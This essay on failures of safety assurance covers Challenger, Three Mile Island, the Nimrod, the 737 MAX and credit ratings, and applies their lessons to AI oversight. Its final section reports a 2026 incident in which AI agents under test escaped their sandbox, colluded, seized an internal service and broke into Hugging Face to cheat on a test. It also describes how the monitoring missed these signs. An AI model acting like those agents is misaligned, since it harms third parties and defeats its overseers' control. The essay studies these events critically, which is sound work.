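Past success had also produced very different estimates of the risk. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights could not show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there is a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets provided better evidence, since 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. Allowing for early design errors and for special care, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but not 1 in 1,000.

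Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on the last flight, to see whether the boosters were a special case. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time after two sample engines ran twice that long without failing. Some turbine blades then cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It justified this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, half of which is 1,900 seconds, above the limit. But two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, so cracking was a maintenance matter.

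Standards had also loosened for the engines, which had not caused a disaster. This suggests that loosening standards was a habit at NASA, rather than something investigators saw in the boosters only because the boosters had failed. It also shows that standards can slip for years without a disaster. Feynman allowed that inspecting for cracks might have been safe enough.

### The night before the launch

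On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any previous launch had been at 53°F. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. That evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F.

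Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy thought it unreasonable to add a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware, answered that the leak on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

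Data existed to quantify the effect of temperature, but the managers compared only flights with damaged rings, which had flown at anything from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the flights without damage are included, three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones would be less than half a percent. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the contrast look a little stronger than it is, but the contrast was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

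Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until it was clear that nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the line and recommended launching. When Marshall's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

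Thiokol had to show at every earlier review that its motor was ready, but this time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until several days later. The new standard was impossible to meet, because even on the flight that killed the crew, five of the six joints between segments held, and a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. When the data are inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, and that night the burden was on the side asking for a delay.

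Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion in which anyone could speak, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be true, because NASA's contract with Thiokol was worth an estimated $800 million, and a customer that large can put pressure on a company without giving an order.

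The disagreement went no higher than Marshall. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the argument with Thiokol. He considered it resolved and a matter for his own level. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the director of Kennedy Space Center and the responsible official at headquarters. No safety staff had been on the call with Thiokol, because nobody thought to invite them.

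### Repairs to NASA, and what recurred with Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a new joint, with independent engineers overseeing its design, and a review of every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It wanted the programme manager to have real authority over the project offices, so that centres such as Marshall could no longer keep problems to themselves. It also called for a flight rate that NASA's resources could support, and for a safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency, which NASA created. At the time of the accident, the chief engineer's staff at headquarters included one person who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another who spent a tenth.

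Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the tank on most flights, and that with each safe landing NASA's staff came to see this as a maintenance problem. They had done the same with the cracked turbine blades, and the foam was a second case of what Vaughan had called normalization of deviance. After a large piece came off in 1983, NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the problem without recording any correction of the cause. Aldrich had cited foam damage to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme managed risk. The Board also reported that safety staff were again silent, although they now had their own office.

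### Three Mile Island and the lesson from Davis-Besse

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a licence, trained operators and written procedures for a loss of cooling water. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

Two instruments misled the operators. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They also watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. With the valve stuck open, this level rose even while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core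 melted.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission* records that a relief valve stuck open there in September 1977 and the pressurizer level rose. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the reactor was not damaged.

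Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood that the operators at Davis-Besse had made a mistake, according to *A Little Background*, a blog post by Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power. On 1 November 1977 one of the engineers, Joe Kelly, suggested in a memo that the company tell its customers. Frank Walters of Nuclear Services, a different department that was responsible for operators' instructions, replied sarcastically that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the company's head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo, warning that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. Thirteen months later, the company had still not sent its customers new instructions.

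Devanney blames the reply partly on a turf war. Walters also judged the operators by the result, much as NASA judged its seals. But the result depended a lot on luck, because a reactor at 9% power gives its operators far more time to recover than one at higher power.

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, including at Davis-Besse, and the company had not told its customers. The Kemeny Commission found that both the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plants, disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. It also found the procedures for a loss of coolant and for the pressurizer inadequate. Operators who followed their instructions could therefore still have made the accident worse.

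Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the plant's utility later filed a four-billion-dollar claim against the NRC for not telling it about Davis-Besse, and that the NRC rejected the claim. Whatever its legal merits, the claim illustrates what it means to be downstream. The utility ran the reactor, but the knowledge it needed came from someone else's reactor and was held by the manufacturer and the regulator.

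In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator and setting up accredited training for operators. It also called for clearer control-room instruments and a systematic way to collect and study experience from all operating plants. The last recommendation most directly addresses what went wrong after Davis-Besse, because it does not depend on one engineer persuading another department.

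### A Nimrod with a completed safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, found that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot-air pipe. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called the accident a pure technical failure. The aircraft had a completed safety case that listed this hazard by number. Nimrod is therefore the closest precedent for a safety case that gave false comfort, although a patrol aircraft is far more familiar than a new AI model.

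BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, compiled the safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000 and notes that the work was retrospective. The Nimrod had been flying for some 30 years, so early drafts were not going to change its design. BAE Systems and the ministry team had to list what could go wrong with the aircraft, judge how serious each hazard was, and show what kept it under control.

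BAE did not finish the task. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire around the hot-air pipe, was in both groups, so BAE had identified the danger without properly assessing it. At handover meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had completed the task. The review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of the hazards, as quoted in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report.

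Two other organisations accepted the case, and BAE's conduct does not explain why, since anyone who read its reports closely could have seen that many hazards were still open. The review found that QinetiQ had supported the work without reading them. The ministry's team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and graded one of them, H73, as tolerable, which the review considered plainly wrong.

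The review saw these lapses as stemming from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes the review as saying that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. A safety case should presume danger, but the people who wrote and checked this one presumed safety, so they saw an open hazard as an unfinished form. Lund described the same reversal, but here it lasted for years and required no pressure on anyone.

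There was another chance to catch the danger in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in a different Nimrod, XV227. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". A team that had kept H73 in view would have had reason to connect the rupture to it. The signed-off safety case made that less likely, because readers would take it to mean that somebody had already dealt with the danger.

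BAE replied to the review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but the safety case had gaps regardless of what started the fire. A critics' web page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, raises a more serious objection, arguing that the decline began earlier than the review said. The review criticised a general for savings of 20% over four years, but the critics say that the direct budget for airworthiness had already suffered three consecutive cuts of 28% from 1991, under an officer whom the review praised. If they are right, the poor safety case was a late result of the decline, and the ministry no longer had the people it needed to produce a better one.

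Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. The review also proposed making safety cases much shorter, having people close to the aircraft write them instead of buying them from contractors, and renaming them "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence, which had already stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, apologised and promised to treat the recommendations as a high priority.

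In the table, the Nimrod timeline starts in 2004, when BAE handed over the safety case with hazard H73 unresolved, although the design was decades older.

| Disaster | Earliest warning | Time to disaster | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | September 1977: a test shows the booster joint opening under pressure | 8 years 4 months | Mostly at Marshall. Headquarters heard the history of damage in August 1985, with advice to keep flying |
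| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | September 1977: a relief valve sticks open at Davis-Besse | 18 months | At Babcock & Wilcox, between the engineers and the department that wrote operators' instructions |
| Nimrod XV230, September 2006 | 2004: BAE hands over the safety case with the fire hazard still open | About 2 years | In the safety case itself, which the ministry and its adviser accepted |

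## When others relied on the certificate: the Boeing 737 MAX and credit ratings

NASA and the Royal Air Force were harmed by systems they operated themselves. An unfounded assurance can also hurt people who never see the evidence behind it. Airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia flew the Boeing 737 MAX after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it. Banks around the world bought American mortgage securities that rating agencies had graded triple-A. In both cases, one institution's mistake spread to several others, most of which did not recheck the evidence.

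### A small function that grew

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which could push the nose up too far in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The fullest account of its development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records.

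As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that are rare on passenger flights. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

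The 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Birds and airport equipment sometimes damage these sensors. If the one in use wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had put an earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

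Boeing accepted a single sensor because its hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to need a backup. The rating depended on pilots reacting in about four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". One slow response doesn't show that most pilots would be slow, but the safety of the design depended on the pilot's speed, and airline pilots would also be unaware that MCAS existed. Boeing recorded the slow test in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had told the FAA.

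Boeing engineers asked the right questions. One asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A meeting later that month decided against a redesign because the experts present thought crews could handle the problem with familiar procedures. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the stronger version without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the slow test had taken place. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the change, so the analysis still described the weaker system.

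### Certification by the manufacturer's staff

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, and the law allows it to delegate. Under a programme set up in 2005, certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply with the rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

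MCAS was among the subjects the FAA delegated to Boeing. In April 2015 the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing. The next month it rejected a related analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its certification engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

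The FAA also had a poor description of what it was delegating. In June 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing says it told regulators many times that MCAS had expanded, and that FAA staff watched the new version during flight tests. But a joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and that the information had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, and apparently nobody there had put them together.

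At least four authorized representatives knew about the slow simulator test, but none reported it to the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered a Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. In February 2017, a month before the certification, unions representing FAA staff warned that checking a manufacturer's work after the fact was unlikely to find unsafe features.

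The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The committee's senior Republicans agreed, in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020), but added that the assumptions behind the process needed to be re-examined. The Democratic staff, by contrast, accused the FAA of regulatory capture. On both parties' accounts, an aircraft could satisfy the process and still be unsafe.

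### What airlines and foreign regulators received

Aviation regulators usually build on the certificate from an aircraft's home country instead of repeating all the work. This policy was reasonable given how safe flying had become. Deaths in airline accidents fell from 1,844 in 1996 to 59 in 2017, according to a memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). A Malaysian airline carried the first 737 MAX passengers two months after the FAA's approval. In 2013, Boeing's employees had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing system in their presentation to the European regulator. Europe's review therefore started from the same misleading description as the American one.

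Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training, a total of $200 million or more on Southwest's firm orders. Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, and the FAA agreed two years later. It estimated that pilots could complete a computer course in about two hours.

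Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual on the same day that Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of the system. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew. When some foreign airlines asked for simulator training, Forkner argued against it and talked one airline out of it. The FAA had already approved the short course by then, which made it easier to dismiss extra training as unnecessary.

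The 737 MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet the warning did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still explained how the warning worked. Safety rules did not require the warning, and it might not have prevented either crash. But a pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the sensors agreed, much as operators at Three Mile Island took an unlit light to mean that a valve was closed.

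### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly fitted, faulty sensor, and MCAS began pushing its nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them. The next morning another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times in the same aircraft before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

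Boeing and the FAA then had more than four months before the second crash.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6–7 November 2018 | Boeing and the FAA advise pilots on faulty sensor readings without naming MCAS |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines after they ask about it |
| December | The FAA estimates that without a fix the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths |
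| December | Boeing acknowledges to the FAA that it did not redo its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign |
| January 2019 | The FAA begins its own detailed review of MCAS, while Boeing argues that pilots need only read about it |
| 8 February | The FAA's draft review finds no breach of the rules |
| 1 March | The FAA warns Boeing that reading alone may not be enough training |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes after another faulty reading, killing all 157 people on board |

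The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it aimed to finish by 12 April 2019. The crash that had already happened suggested that the danger was greater than the December estimate implied, although a single crash is weak evidence about a rate. The estimate of 15 crashes over several decades of service comes to roughly one every two or three years, which can make the risk over a few months seem small and the decision look defensible. But the 737 MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months, when the fleet was still a fraction of its planned size.

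HSToday reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA's actions after the accidents were consistent with its risk assessment process. But the estimate does not seem to have reached the people who most needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, was not familiar with the estimate's details when committee staff interviewed him in December 2019.

In the draft review, the FAA also determined that Boeing's information was so unclear and incomplete that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. A foreign regulator that read the entire safety assessment would therefore still have missed the danger.

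Better maintenance at Lion Air, which had a poor safety record, might well have prevented the first crash. Investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's repair because they showed a different aircraft. Some people blamed the airlines, but the certificate was meant to cover ordinary airlines, and sensors fail even at careful ones.

Within three days of the second crash, China, the European Union, Canada and others had grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA was the last aviation authority to ground it, on 13 March. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), the FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March but found it hard to compare with data from the Lion Air flight, and some of the information it was receiving suggested that MCAS was not involved. The other regulators knew less about the aircraft, but they were no longer willing to assume it was safe and grounded it without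 waiting, as the FAA did, for evidence of a danger.

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. Southwest alone had 34 of the grounded aircraft. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training after all, and its new software takes readings from both sensors.

### How triple-A ratings failed

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the highest. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issue most ratings. Investors used to pay for them, but since the 1970s the seller of a security has usually paid, and a seller who expects a low grade can go to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's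 revenue that year.

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and divides the income from them into slices. The senior slices lose money only after losses have wiped out the junior ones. A senior slice can therefore be much safer than the loans behind it, as long as the loans don't default together.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior slice loses money only if more than 200 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice will almost never lose money. Now suppose there is a one in 50 chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, in which 30% of the borrowers default, and that otherwise 4.5% do. Each loan still has about a 5% chance of default, so an analyst who examined the loans one by one would see no difference, but the senior slice now has a one in 50 chance of losing money.

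The agencies' models relied largely on data from years when house prices were rising, and gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall. The agencies then made the same mistake with collateralized debt obligations, which banks built from the junior slices of many pools. They rated about 80% of these securities triple-A, reasoning that slices from different pools were unlikely to fail together. But a nationwide fall in prices would hit the junior slices of every pool at once, just as a shared weakness can make several safeguards fail together.

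According to the Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Many of the downgraded securities eventually repaid most of what they owed. But a triple-A rating was supposed to mean that a downgrade was very unlikely. And a bank that has borrowed heavily can fail when its assets lose value, even if those assets later recover.

### From the rating to the bank to the public

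Ratings were also part of the law. American regulators had restricted banks to investment-grade bonds since the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers needed to the ratings of their holdings. Money-market funds could buy only highly rated debt. Under a 2001 rule, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated triple-A or double-A. A bank could exchange its loans for securities backed by similar loans and cut the capital it needed by more than half. If the rating was wrong, the bank held a riskier asset than it thought and had less capital to absorb the loss.

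Citigroup kept about $40 billion of the most senior slices. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Commission that it would not have been useful for anyone to point them out to him, because a loss had seemed so unlikely. The insurer AIG had guaranteed similar slices for other banks. When the agencies downgraded AIG itself in September 2008, its contracts required it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have. The government lent AIG $85 billion, and its total commitments to the company eventually exceeded $180 billion.

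Taxpayers thus took on risks they had never heard of, and the damage went well beyond the rescues. The Commission wrote that by early 2011 households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth and about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure. Bad ratings were only one cause. The Commission's majority thought the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, but three dissenting members listed ratings among ten causes, and a fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government housing policy.

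There had been early signs. House prices stopped rising in 2006, and a growing number of borrowers missed their first payments. The most direct evidence came from Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks hired to check samples of loans before buying them. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton found that 28% of the loans it checked failed to meet the lenders' own standards, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway. Clayton's former president testified that the firm had offered its results to the rating agencies, but none took them. Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, months after market prices for the riskier mortgage securities had started to fall sharply.

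### How far the comparison with AI holds

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier AI development now relies on the kind of self-certification that Congress criticised at Boeing. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had in one respect, because they largely write their own standards, whereas Boeing's representatives applied the FAA's. If developers choose and pay their outside evaluators, those evaluators will be in much the same position as the rating agencies. Barkett and colleagues recommend funding evaluators from other sources and giving them access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

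But MCAS is a less straightforward example of weakened oversight than they suggest. They point out that FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers. In the cases that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes, the engineers had objected to how the rudder cables were protected on the 737 MAX and to changes in lightning protection on the 787. The engineers did not understand MCAS well enough to object to it. Giving them more authority would not have helped much without better information, and the same is likely to be true of people who evaluate AI models.

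A more serious problem is that all these cases are failures. Barkett and colleagues chose theirs because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in disaster. The wider record is far less alarming. The FAA has delegated certification for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Yet from 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. Sellers had been paying rating agencies for three decades before 2008, and the agencies' ratings of ordinary companies held up much better than their mortgage ratings.

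Self-certification and payment by the seller are therefore poor predictors of disaster on their own. In both cases, assurance failed when a process that had earned its reputation on more familiar products was used to assess something new. MCAS was new to passenger aircraft, and the riskier mortgage securities had never been through a national fall in house prices. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, but if the pattern is real, it is bad news for AI developers, because each of their models can do things that earlier ones could not.

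Hindsight is a problem here too, since the FAA counted 234,425 emails from before the first crash that mentioned MCAS or the angle sensors. An engineer's worried question is weak evidence because engineers ask many such questions about aircraft that never crash. The better signals were measurements that people had already compared with a standard. Boeing staff called the slow simulator test catastrophic six years before the first crash, and Clayton checked loans against the lenders' written rules.

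Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the theory comes from physical engineering, where an inspector can measure the damage to a seal. In AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system works. This difference matters less for the two cases here than for Challenger or Nimrod, because MCAS was software that did what its designers had specified and the ratings came from statistical models. But an engineer could read the rules that MCAS followed, and nobody can read a large neural network that way. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because problems that people cannot see go uncorrected.

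Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies know and write far more about their risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator did. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published a report on its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, while Boeing kept quiet for years about a simulator test in which its pilot reacted slowly. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does little good while the incentives stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Openness helps when readers have a reason to look for mistakes. The rating agencies, a partial precedent, published their methods, and banks used them to design securities that only just qualified for triple-A.

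Barkett and colleagues also name as a limitation that they treat companies and governments as if both responded to competition in the same way. A company that delays a model may lose customers, while a government may fear losing a war, so a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

These cases show that an unsafe system can pass an approved process even when everyone follows it, or change after its assessment while people go on relying on the old result. Several institutions can then accept the system without any of them having checked the evidence. One example is enough to prove that something can happen, but the cases cannot show how likely an AI developer is to have a disaster, or even that the same mechanisms are at work in AI companies today. To learn that, researchers need evidence from the companies themselves, including from releases where nothing went wrong.

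## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security holes. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test.

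Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately but made contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, powered the rest. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

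The technical report dates many events to the minute, so readers can follow what people at OpenAI knew at each stage. But there is little evidence about the company's decisions beyond its own account.

### From the first odd behaviour to disclosure

The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents with tasks they cannot complete try to reach the internet and start asking one another for help | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Training continues |
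| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which also notices an agent communicating without permission | OpenAI does not say |
| 26–27 June | Agents take over an internal software service, and a monitoring tool raises an alert the next day | Responders trace the alert to ExploitGym and to the agents' contact with one another, but apparently miss the takeover | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
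| 4–5 July | The service crashes under the agents' activity, and monitoring raises another alert | Incident responders, who now find the takeover | They take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI repairs the service | The security team, and JFrog, which makes the software | They rebuild the service and block the known route to a takeover |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests restart | The leaders of the response know about the takeover but not about the agents' contact | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart |
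| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | The tests continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as it reports | The tests continue |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI learns of it from the announcement | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders, who see no link to Hugging Face yet | They begin stopping ExploitGym that day |
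| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies, which compare their findings | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

OpenAI found what the first row describes only by searching the records of millions of runs after the attack. It found one trace of agents using the internal service unexpectedly as early as 20 April. It also found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 13 and 26 May, although it has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have picked out one agent's failed attempt on 8 May. But people did see the signs listed for late May, 27 June and 5 July at the time.

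### Where each warning stopped

In late May, the team saw an agent communicating without permission and agents on the internet when they should not have been. Responders to the alert of 27 June saw the agents' unauthorized communication again, along with suspicious activity on the research network. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken full control of an internal service. Anyone who had known all of this would have had good reason to think the agents were working together to escape.

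Apparently nobody knew all of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July break-in were unaware of the agents' means of contact and did not see why it mattered. This is odd because responders had traced an alert to this contact eight days earlier. The finding must have stopped somewhere between the on-call staff and the leaders, much as the engineers' objections to launching Challenger stopped at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. OpenAI does not explain where or why this happened.

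The advice of 27 June is easier to understand, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. Once somebody traces an alert about attack-like behaviour to ExploitGym, it has an obvious innocent explanation. The on-call staff may have reasoned that way, although OpenAI has not published their reasons. A test of a dangerous ability produces many of the same signs as the danger itself, and staff who watch such tests every day will learn to discount them. The agents' contact with each other should have stood out, because the test did not call for it.

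On 5 July the team preserved the evidence, revoked credentials, closed the hole and reported it to the software's maker, which was a thorough response by the standards of ordinary computer security. But it treated the takeover as a software fault and restarted the tests two days later without having worked out why the agents had taken over the service. The repair seemed to hold at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but about 35 hours later agents were back on the internet.

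News accounts have tended to make the record simpler and more damning than it is. The summary in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI's report, these events were a month apart and involved different staff. OpenAI also did not say, as the title claims, that the signals could have prevented the breach. Its technical report says only that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post it published the same day says they "should have". OpenAI accepts more blame in the blog post, but neither document says what an earlier response would have achieved.

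According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs that OpenAI started from 7 July, so stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack. An earlier response would have helped only if someone had also investigated what the agents were trying to do and delayed the new runs until they knew.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", according to the report quoted in Fortune (2026). For at least three days after the announcement, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

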